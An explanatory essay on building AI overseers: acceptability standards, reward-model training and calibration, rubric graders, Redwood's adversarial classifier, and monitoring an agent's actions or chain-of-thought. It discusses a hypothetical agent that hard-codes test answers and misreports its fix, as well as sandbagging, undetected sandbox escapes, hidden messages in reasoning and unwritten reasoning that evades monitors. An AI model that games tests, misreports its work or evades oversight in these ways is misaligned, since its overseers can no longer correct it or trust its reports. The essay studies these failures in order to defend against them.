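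Even the payroll case can be hard to judge. Suppose the agent hard-codes the three salaries and describes the change as "temporary values so the tests pass; real fix still needed". The work is poor but the description is honest, whereas "fixed rounding error" would be deceptive. The description "updated function to satisfy tests" is true, but a hurried reviewer will misread it. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the agent expected the reviewer to believe, and two careful judges might disagree about that.

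Christiano didn't think the line between benign and malign failures was always sharp. In a February 2018 essay, an earlier version of the one with the chess example, he called a failure benign when a system meets a new situation and performs badly, and malign when it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. He gave the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search applies all of the system's ability to something the person doesn't want, so an ordinary error in prediction causes a malign failure. He hoped to get a sharper distinction by aiming for corrigible behaviour, meaning that a system doesn't interfere with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, but he called this hope highly speculative.

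Even if acceptable behavior is clearly defined, only a very capable overseer may be able to recognize violations. Christiano warned that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, and concluded that the judge should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

### Harm as a side effect

Wentworth objected, in a reply to Lanham's post, that a model could do great harm as a side effect without an objectionable line in its reasoning. He later made the same point in his own post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022). The objection applies to the acceptability standard as well as to Lanham's proposal.

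The obvious fix is to make the model consider whether its plan would kill many people, but Wentworth thought this too narrow, because a plan could destroy things people value in countless other ways and nobody will think of all the questions beforehand. He thought asking the AI which questions to ask wouldn't help, because only an AI with the right values would answer well. Another participant suggested using many models, trained and prompted differently, to look for harmful side effects, arguing that they would struggle to coordinate if they could communicate only in readable text. Wentworth replied that the deeper problem was the lack of any training signal for reliably good answers. A third participant thought that training on many examples where human welfare matters might teach a model to care about it generally, and Wentworth gave that roughly a 10 per cent chance.

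Lanham answered that she was targeting only reasoning people would disapprove of, which is a fair defence of the research direction. How big a concession this is depends on how likely an AI is to cause a disaster without thinking about the people it harms. One critic of Wentworth accepted that an AI might harm people because they stood in its way, but doubted that it would gain power over them without planning to. People resist, and a system that has to overcome their resistance will usually have to think about them. If so, the most serious cases would leave something in the reasoning for an overseer to find, at least until a system was powerful enough to ignore human resistance.

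The objection is stronger against Christiano's first condition. A model could have only innocent intentions, earn a high average reward, and still cause one enormous accident, and nobody would be happy with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) treats avoiding side effects as a separate research problem and traces it to a wrong objective. On that view, a better reward should deal with side effects, but a reward that works on average gives weak protection against rare disasters.

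A developer could instead declare all catastrophic side effects unacceptable, whatever the intention. That threatens the second condition, because the model would have to foresee every disaster and might put much of its effort into guarding against them. A middle course is to hold the model responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. In the case of the renamed database column, the overseer would then ask whether the payroll agent had access to the pension code and should have checked it. This standard resembles legal negligence and is stricter for more capable models, which can foresee more. It also requires the overseer to estimate what the overseen model could have foreseen, even when the chain of thought never mentions pensions.

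## Training a language model to give an acceptability score

After deciding what counts as acceptable, a developer writes the standard down, collects examples of a model's work, gets them labeled and trains a language model on the labeled examples to serve as the overseer. The developer then checks the overseer's scores against what turns out to be acceptable and retrains it on the errors.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, followed these steps with a deliberately simple standard. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that wrote the next sentence of a story and a second model, the classifier, that had to reject any sentence in which someone gets hurt. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but the team wanted a rule that non-experts could apply so that it could test how close a classifier can get to never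 missing an injury.

### Writing the standard and collecting examples

A written standard has to cover borderline cases, because labellers who interpret it differently will give the overseer contradictory examples. Under Redwood's rule, a sentence failed if it described or implied a new physical injury to a person or animal, or the worsening of an existing one. The implication can be unclear, as in a test case where a character is told that he looked bad the last time he was seen, which could mean he was wounded or just drunk. A standard for the payroll agent would also need to cover whether "updated function to satisfy tests" is acceptable, since it is true but misleads a hurried reviewer.

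Unacceptable work is usually rare, so examples of it are hard to collect. About 2.4 per cent of the story model's sentences contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues picked story openings that were more likely to lead to injuries, which raised the share to 10 per cent of their 166,210 training examples. They also repeated the examples with injuries up to five times during training.

### Where the labels come from

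People are the obvious source of labels. Redwood's contractors marked each training example as injurious, not injurious or "Unsure", and the team counted "Unsure" as injurious so that the classifier would err towards rejecting. Two contractors labelled each of the 100,033 test examples, and a third settled disagreements. Human labelling worked here because almost anyone can recognise an injury. When the material is harder to judge, an overseer can learn its labellers' mistakes.

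Published labels can be wrong too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 automatic judges on public benchmarks, and a team member rechecked many of the cases where judges had been marked wrong. On one benchmark of factual answers, two of the judges had both been marked wrong on 26 of the rechecked cases. In 24 of those, the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label.

A second language model can also supply labels by applying written principles or a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from, and another model checks a response against them. If *c*ⱼ is 1 when the response meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is that criterion's weight, the score is

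Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ.

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose a rubric for the payroll repair has two essential criteria (the tests pass, the description is honest), an important one (the code is readable) and an optional one (the code has comments). The fake repair fails only on honesty, so it scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. Under an acceptability standard, the lie alone should be enough to reject the work, even though 0.67 may be a fair grade for its overall quality.

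That stricter rule requires a more accurate grader. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model grader agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3 per cent of 664 rubric items. If its disagreements were independent, it would match them on every item of a ten-item rubric only about a third of the time (0.893¹⁰ ≈ 0.32). Asking the grader simple questions helps. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, by Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), a model marking short student answers agreed well with experts on yes-or-no judgements but less well as the rubric's scale became finer.

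Consistent verdicts are weaker evidence of a grader's accuracy than agreement with people. A grader in *Rubricon* (2026) gave the same verdict on 97.2 per cent of criteria across repeated runs, but a grader can repeat the same mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric increased model judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

The third source is cases that someone constructed to have a known answer. A programmer could take a working payroll function, replace the calculation with three fixed salaries, and label the result unacceptable without judging anything. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a grader on pairs of sound and deliberately damaged reasoning, then used it to train a model that plans solutions. The resulting models averaged 54.9 per cent on the test problems, compared with 51.5 per cent when a general model graded with the same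 rubric.

An overseer trained on constructed cases learns about the flaws that someone thought to include. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested judges on pairs of correct and deliberately wrong mathematical proofs. Five specialised judges preferred the correct proof in 94 to 100 per cent of pairs when the wrong one contained stray Python code, but in only 0 to 22 per cent when the wrong one was long and wordy. Tests using only the stray-code pairs would have made these judges look nearly perfect.

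### Expensive to discover, cheap to verify

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argued in 2026 that developers could produce a very large number of labels for many oversight tasks. Many of these tasks involve cases that are hard to find but easy to verify. For example, it may take a long search to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware, but a person or a model can quickly confirm one once it is found. Developers can use the confirmed cases to train specialised overseers, which might become better at oversight than their general ability would suggest.

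Steinhardt's main example is a model that describes neurons, the individual units of a network. For each neuron, the researchers generated many candidate descriptions of the text that activates it. A second model used each description to predict the neuron's activity. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual activity, so no one had to decide which descriptions sounded right. They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the descriptions that gave the best predictions. The fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger. Steinhardt accepted that the small model could raise its scores a little by writing descriptions that suited the predicting model, but on spot checks the higher-scoring descriptions did look better.

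One reader asked how this would work for cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers, which also takes a lot of work to verify. Steinhardt hoped that such cases would break down into simpler properties that people could check. These searches also supply mainly "unacceptable" labels, because failing to find malware doesn't show that there is none, and an overseer needs "acceptable" labels too.

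### Three ways to get a number

A language model normally produces text, so one way to get a score from it is to add an output layer. Before the model predicts the next word, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, *h*. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant, *b*, giving *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. If *z* is −2 for the payroll agent's change, the score is 0.12. Scoring this way is fast and takes little compute, but the new layer must be trained on labelled examples, and the score comes without reasons. Redwood fine-tuned a small language model, with 304 million weights, as a classifier of this general kind.

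Another way is to ask the model whether the change is acceptable or unacceptable and read off the probability it gives to each word. Suppose it gives 0.09 to "acceptable", 0.66 to "unacceptable" and the remaining 0.25 to other words. The score is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.66) = 0.12. This works without extra training, though fine-tuning can improve it. The same method works for ratings, where the score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities.

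The overseer can also write an assessment that ends in a grade. It could work through what the payroll function does with a fourth salary before grading it, and a person can read the assessment afterwards. But this takes longer, and the grades are coarse. Averaging the grades from several assessments gives a finer score but takes more compute. Judges also use the scale differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had to calibrate each judge separately for each kind of task, because the judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 10 but favoured different parts of that range.

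The wording of the question can also affect the answer. JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities but no text, accepts a yes-or-no question as a choice between two labels, a statement to confirm or a two-level scale. Li and colleagues found that JEV could give different answers to these equivalent forms.

### Training on yes-or-no labels

For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy. With *y* = 1 for acceptable, *y* = 0 for unacceptable and *s* for the score, the loss on one example is

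*L* = −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)].

The fake repair has *y* = 0, so a score of 0.12 gives a loss of −ln 0.88 = 0.13, whereas a score of 0.9 would give a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, so it corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

This loss is also lowest when the overseer's scores are calibrated, at least on data like the training data. Suppose the overseer can't tell 100 changes apart, and 12 of them are acceptable. If it scores them all at 0.12, the average loss is 0.37, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.56 at 0.01. In general, if a fraction *q* of indistinguishable cases is acceptable, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives *s* = *q*.

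### Training on comparisons

Developers train many reward models on comparisons instead. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be confident which of two answers is better. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a number *r* and sets

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)).

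If the honest but broken repair has *r* = 2.0 and the fake repair has *r* = 0.5, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the honest one with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose the honest repair, the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. This is binary cross-entropy again, applied to the difference between two scores. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number per answer captures them and that it doesn't matter who the rater is. Real preferences often violate these assumptions.

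The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction and every loss the same. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Because raters normally compare answers to the same request, the scores' arbitrary zero point can differ from one request to the next.

Suppose both answers to one request are fake repairs, a tidy one with *r* = 3 and a clumsy one with *r* = 1. Both answers to another request are honest repairs, with *r* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.5. A threshold at zero would let both fakes through and block one of the honest repairs. Subtracting 10 from both fakes' scores would block them and fit the comparisons equally well, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons which set of scores to use. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises converting such scores into probabilities with a separate calibration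 step before using them as a safety check.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this matters when a developer picks the best answers from a pool covering many requests. They trained some reward models on people's actual ratings and others only on how ratings differed between answers to the same request. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained on differences were slightly better at ranking answers to one request (76.1 against 75.3 per cent), but the answers they picked from the pool were 0.12 points worse on a scale of 0 to 4.

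They also tested six existing reward models, three of them trained on comparisons. They shifted the scores so that each request had the same baseline. This left every ranking within a request unchanged, but all six models then picked worse answers from the pool. So even comparison scores carried some useful information about overall quality, although the training hadn't guaranteed it.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the scale a real zero by letting labellers reject every answer. Rejection gets a fixed score of 0, and the probability of choosing answer *i* becomes

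e^*R*ᵢ / (1 + Σ e^*R*ⱼ).

If two answers have scores of 1 and −1, a labeller should choose the first 67 per cent of the time, the second 9 per cent of the time and neither 24 per cent of the time. A positive score now means that a labeller is more likely to choose the answer than to choose neither. With only one answer, the formula reduces to σ(*R*), the same as for a yes-or-no label.

Without the option to reject, picking the highest-scoring of several answers can mean picking the least bad of a bad set. In Rho and Lee's tests, this selected more than twice as many unacceptable answers when the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Their method cut such failures by 70 per cent in a setting based on film reviews. The meaning of zero on the scale still depends on why the labellers reject answers. If they reject the payroll agent's honest repair because it doesn't work, the scale measures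 usefulness. To get an acceptability score, the developer has to ask them to reject only what the standard forbids.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a developer groups labelled test cases by score and counts how many in each group were acceptable. If only 150 of 200 cases with a score of about 0.9 were acceptable, the overseer is overconfident at that level. Checking very high scores takes far more data, because only about one in 1,000 cases that deserve a score of 0.999 will be unacceptable.

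Adding examples of rare violations distorts the scores. Rho and Lee give the correction for changing the mix of labels in the training data. Suppose 2.4 per cent of real cases are unacceptable, as in Redwood's stories, but the developer trains the overseer on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases. The true odds that a case is acceptable are then about 41 times what the score implies (0.976/0.024), so a score of 0.12 would mean a true probability of about 0.85. The ranking of cases is still correct, so the developer can correct the probabilities afterwards. Redwood avoided the problem by choosing its cut-off from measured results instead of treating the scores as true probabilities.

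Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. The developer converts each score to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by a constant *T* and converts it back. With *T* above 1, scores move towards 0.5. Li and colleagues fitted *T* for the JEV judge on small samples from three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. These values would change a score of 0.95 to 0.99, 0.80 and 0.66 respectively. On new data, the adjustment improved the probabilities for one benchmark and made them worse for the other two. A developer therefore can't calibrate an overseer once and assume the calibration will hold for other kinds of work.

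Even so, JEV's confidence indicated how likely it was to be right. It was right in 55 per cent of cases where its confidence was below 0.6 and in 98 per cent where it reported complete confidence. It could therefore pass doubtful cases to a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41 per cent of the price.

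### Retraining on errors: Redwood's classifier

With a strict cut-off, Redwood's first classifier reduced the share of injurious sentences in ordinary stories from about 2.4 per cent to an estimated 0.003 per cent. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people rated the quality of the remaining text nearly the same as before.

The team then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier would accept, first unaided and later with software that suggested changes. A language model also paraphrased some of the successful examples. Other people labelled the results, and the team retrained the classifier on them. To make the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one it added, 18,910 in all.

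On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test set contained 2,447 injurious sentences, and the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Of the four sentences that at least one version of the classifier missed, the researchers called only one clearly injurious.

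In the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure when deliberately attacking the classifier, from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A determined person could still break the classifier in under an hour.

In a retrospective that September, Redwood Research called the tone of its original announcement too positive. A team member had spent about 40 minutes writing a passage that plainly described a character's violent death, and the retrained classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious. The classifier had also learned little from the attack examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, it called more than 99 per cent of new attack examples harmless, although people had labelled most such examples injurious.

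Redwood suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of attacks by Redwood's contractors. Redwood had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, so the contractors could keep using the same tricks. They had also mostly found borderline injuries, because Redwood had asked them for the lowest score they could get rather than the worst injury. The retrospective recommends retraining much more often and rewarding people for finding the most serious failures.

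Some of the failures probably happened because the classifier was small. A model that doesn't understand that a sentence implies a death will let it through by accident, and a current model would make fewer such mistakes. Redwood thought that later projects should study failures that require skill, which are closer to deliberate deception. So the project is better evidence of how hard it is to eliminate failures entirely than of how well a modern overseer would detect a lying agent.

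### How accurate graders are

Most benchmarks of reward models and judges test whether they can pick the best of several answers. These benchmarks cover many of the abilities an overseer needs, but they don't directly test whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable. Li and colleagues compared three quite different judges: a reward model with 8 billion weights, the text-free JEV, and GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned briefly before each verdict. The table shows how often each was right.

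| Judge | Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | Difficult correctness (JudgeBench) | Pairs where the worse answer is more elaborate (RM-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 94.0% | 71.1% | 70.6% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 90.1% |

The small reward model scored highest on ordinary preferences. JEV scored within about two points of GPT-6 on tasks where it could find the verdict in the text, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. Where it had to work something out for itself, it fell further behind, by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The gap is largest where you would expect reasoning to help, but these are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of it. GPT-6 cost about 277 times as much per judgement and took about 13 times as long.

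A smaller judge that writes out its verdict can also do well. One in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, while a judge with 235 billion weights scored 87.3, and most of the difference came from the hardest pairs. But *JudgePanel* (2026) found that models trained specifically to judge didn't consistently beat general models, and that reinforcement learning alone produced weaker judges than training that began with good examples.

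Graders are weakest on free-form prose with nothing to check it against. Li and colleagues asked three judges, without giving them any evidence, whether general answers contained invented facts. The judges agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 per cent of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. This is a serious problem for an overseer because a threshold on the score would not filter out these errors. GPT-6 was not among the three, so a stronger judge may do better.

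*RewardBench 2* (2025) found leading reward models weakest on following precise instructions, mathematics and factual accuracy. One of the best scored 94 per cent on safety questions but only 50 per cent on instructions. *OSReward* (2026) reports that judges of agents that operate a computer were right about 90 per cent of the time overall, but on the hard cases the best two recognised only about 70 per cent of both failures and successes. Failures that depended on reading the screen were harder to catch than faulty plans written out in the agent's reasoning. The most common mistake was to accept a task that the agent hadn't finished, and the payroll agent's fake repair is a task of this kind.

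Rubrics help if they contain the right criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident. Ordinary judges picked the better answer in 40 to 47 per cent of pairs, worse than guessing, and judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58 per cent. Rubrics written by people raised accuracy by a further 27 points. The models could check criteria fairly well but often left out important ones, especially requirements that the request only implied, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

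A model can even judge worse when it uses a rubric it wrote itself. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a reasoning model scored 67.6 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 60.6 with its own. This is consistent with RubricBench, whose pairs were chosen to mislead judges that rely on appearances, because a mediocre checklist may be better than a superficial impression but worse than careful reasoning.

The source of the criteria also matters in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions. It scored 23.9 per cent when the grader simply gave marks out of ten, 32.0 per cent with model-written rubrics, and 35.9 per cent when the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer. With rubrics written by people, it scored 34.8 per cent. For an acceptability score, this suggests that people should spend their limited time on the standard and on good reference cases, and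 leave much of the checking to models.

### Transluce's plan for a general overseer

Each overseer so far learns one standard from one collection of labels. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a single model to answer many questions about another model, including whether it cheats on its tasks or has a goal it would deny. The plan is to express each question as a short program that experiments on the overseen model and records the results.

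One of its examples concerns sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the overseen model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A judge model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If answers to the unlabelled tasks average more than 1.5 points higher, the program records sandbagging.

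The overseer then trains on the text of such programs and their results, learning to predict each result from what comes before it. The order of the results determines which question the overseer learns to answer. If the program prints "gap above 1.5: true" before the kind of task, predicting the kind of task means answering "on what kinds of task does this model sandbag?" The overseer can then propose an answer, and a person can run the program to check it.

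Transluce expects to draw about 100,000 programs from experiments in published papers and run each with about 10,000 different inputs. That would give a billion training sequences, or about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough to train a fairly large language model. Transluce plans to start with about 10,000 sequences and a model of 1 to 8 billion weights, and to scale up only if training on many tasks also improves performance on each one. It would then use reinforcement learning to find behaviour too rare to find by prediction alone, and afterwards fine-tune the model so that people could ask it questions in ordinary language. Transluce has not yet reported any results from this plan.

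This approach is attractive because each result is what the program produced, so the training data can't be mislabelled in the usual sense. But the result may not answer the question people care about. For example, the sandbagging program relies on a judge model, and if the judge mistakes a brief answer for an unskilled one, the program will wrongly record sandbagging. People would still need to check that each program measures what they intend it to measure.

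Such an overseer would search for situations in which the payroll agent misbehaves, which is closer to judging the whole model than to scoring the agent's latest change. Once people had confirmed the cases it found, a developer could add them to the training data of an overseer that scores individual changes.

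## What the overseer reads: actions, written reasoning or internal activations

An overseer's accuracy also depends on what its developer gives it to read. It can read the overseen model's actions, its written reasoning, or its activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

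### Actions

An agent's actions are its tool calls and outputs, such as the commands it runs, the files it edits and the messages it sends. In the payroll case, the overseer would get the new function, the log of the two failed fixes and the description "fixed rounding error". This evidence doesn't depend on the agent being honest about its reasons, and it also covers unintended harm. If the agent renames a database column, the command appears in the log even if the agent never mentions pensions in its reasoning.

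Actions reveal less about intent, as the three hard-coded salaries showed. A harmful action can also look like routine work. AISI tested how often this happens by having models try to break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The rate was 32 per cent for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by a code name.

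The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64 per cent of the total. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the test measures what the model can do when asked and is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. Reading actions seems to work best when the misbehaviour takes a lot of conspicuous work, and the fake payroll repair does not.

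### How much written reasoning adds

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much access to an agent's written reasoning helps an overseer catch cheating. Their agent, from the same family as OpenAI's o3-mini, had learned during training to pass programming tests without solving the problems. The overseer, a weaker model called GPT-4o, caught 60 per cent of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions and 95 per cent when it could read the agent's reasoning.

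The agent often stated its plan in plain words, and recognising such a statement takes much less skill than working out from the code that something is wrong. This is encouraging for overseeing strong models with weaker ones. But the agent had no particular reason to hide its plans, and the comparison covered kinds of cheating that the researchers already knew about.

A developer can also ask the overseen model for more reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that overseers did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the overseers the reasoning behind its replies. For example, the firm could ask the payroll agent why its function returns three fixed figures. The agent would have to admit the shortcut, invent a reason or not answer, and an overseer could use any of these.

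Written reasoning is less useful to an overseer when both it and the actions look innocent. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes successful monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. Even perfectly candid reasoning doesn't help if the overseer is too weak to understand it or colludes with the model that wrote it. If each condition held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 77 per cent.

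### Testing whether the reasoning is authentic

Written reasoning is good evidence only if it is authentic in Lanham's sense. The main requirement is that the text produces the answer, which experimenters can test by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

In one test, the experimenter deletes the end of the model's written reasoning, say the last six of eight steps, and asks for the answer straight away. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps and may have written them to justify a conclusion it had already reached. If the answer changes, the deleted steps were affecting it.

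Another test inserts a mistake into the agent's written reasoning. Suppose the payroll agent writes that overtime counts at 1.5 times the normal rate. The experimenter changes this to 1.2 and lets the agent continue. If the final figure reflects the wrong rate, the agent was using its text. If the figure is still right, the agent may have ignored its text, which is a bad sign, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner should. The experimenter has to read the later steps to find out which happened. A written correction is reassuring, while a correct figure without one suggests that the real calculation happened outside the text.

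Paraphrasing can test for hidden messages in the reasoning. A second model rewrites the reasoning in different words, and the overseen model answers from the new version. Unchanged accuracy is reassuring here because it suggests that the model relied on the ordinary meaning of its words. A drop in accuracy could mean that the original wording carried extra information, or only that the paraphrase lost a detail.

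Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like these on eight sets of multiple-choice questions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of the sets, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so there was no sign of hidden messages. A model that answers an easy science question the same way with and without reasoning may just know the answer, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

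*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues for a weaker requirement than full authenticity. The written reasoning needn't accurately represent everything behind an answer. A model may reason internally about harmless tasks, as long as it can't carry out dangerous ones without writing its reasoning in a form an overseer can understand. Developers can test this by taking away the written reasoning and seeing whether the model can still do the dangerous task. The requirement isn't met if the model can do that task with no written reasoning or with encoded reasoning.

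*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two simpler measures, taken on hard tasks that the model solves. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. These measures are useful as an early warning because a model would score lower if its text became garbled or started skipping steps. They don't test whether the text matches the model's real reasoning, and they can't detect text that a model wrote to mislead whoever measures it. The payroll agent could score well on both by writing a clear, complete and false account of a rounding error.

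Developers may also be able to train for more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning *C* carries information about its own output *Y*. The standard measure for this is mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the reasoning and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the payroll agent will submit a real repair or a fake one. That is one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that settles the question carries one bit of information, and a vague paragraph about rounding carries none.

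The method needs no labels and no overseer during training. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to hide things from a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method helped overseers predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the answer. A weakness of the reward is that text can predict an output without giving the true reason for it. For example, a reader can predict exactly what an agent will submit from "I'll return three fixed figures because the firm needs a temporary fix", but the agent may be lying about its reason.

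### The cost of putting decisions into words

The main objection to requiring written reasoning is still the legibility penalty, the performance a model loses by having to explain its decisions. Language models have learned very many weak correlations from their training text, and a model limited to what it can justify in words could not use many of them.

Readers of Lanham's proposal also warned that rewarding a model for correct answers could encourage it to pack more meaning into each word than a person would, so its reasoning might drift away from ordinary language. The developer can penalise the drift, but this may preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. One reader expected the problem to get worse over time, because large machine learning systems that learn a whole task from start to finish have tended to overtake systems with human-readable intermediate steps.

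The best reply came from the same reader, who pointed out that the penalty is small in mathematics and programming, and that the internet and remote work have moved much of the rest of the economy into text. A model that reasons legibly might therefore be good enough at most of the valuable work.

I think the objection mixes up two requirements that differ greatly in how much developers must give up to meet them. In 2022, developers gave up nothing by asking a model to write out its steps, since this usually improved the answers. They give up much more if the text must contain *everything* that affects the answer, because the model then can't use weak correlations. The weaker requirement in the safety-case roadmap avoids most of this loss, since the model may still use anything on harmless tasks. But if models learn to do the same work without writing, even asking for written steps will have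 a downside, because developers will pay for text the models don't need.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

A model's written reasoning would be less useful to an overseer if the model could solve problems without writing out the steps, or could control what the written steps contain. Researchers tracked both abilities in 2026.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how both abilities depend on the way OpenAI builds its models. They found that lower perplexity improved reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely next words. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. Ordinary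 progress may therefore make the reasoning harder to monitor as a by-product. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and asks every leading developer to publish figures on it.

AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large. It matters for oversight because many unacceptable acts need far less thought than these problems, such as deciding to hard-code three salaries, which would take a programmer perhaps a minute.

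Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without written steps. One candidate is the looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Looping lets a model do more work between written words, which is the opposite of the effect of Lanham's suggestion to use fewer layers. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looped models called Ouro on eight tasks and compared four passes with eight. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the reasoning, so a developer can't assume that a model that still writes a lot is still easy to monitor.

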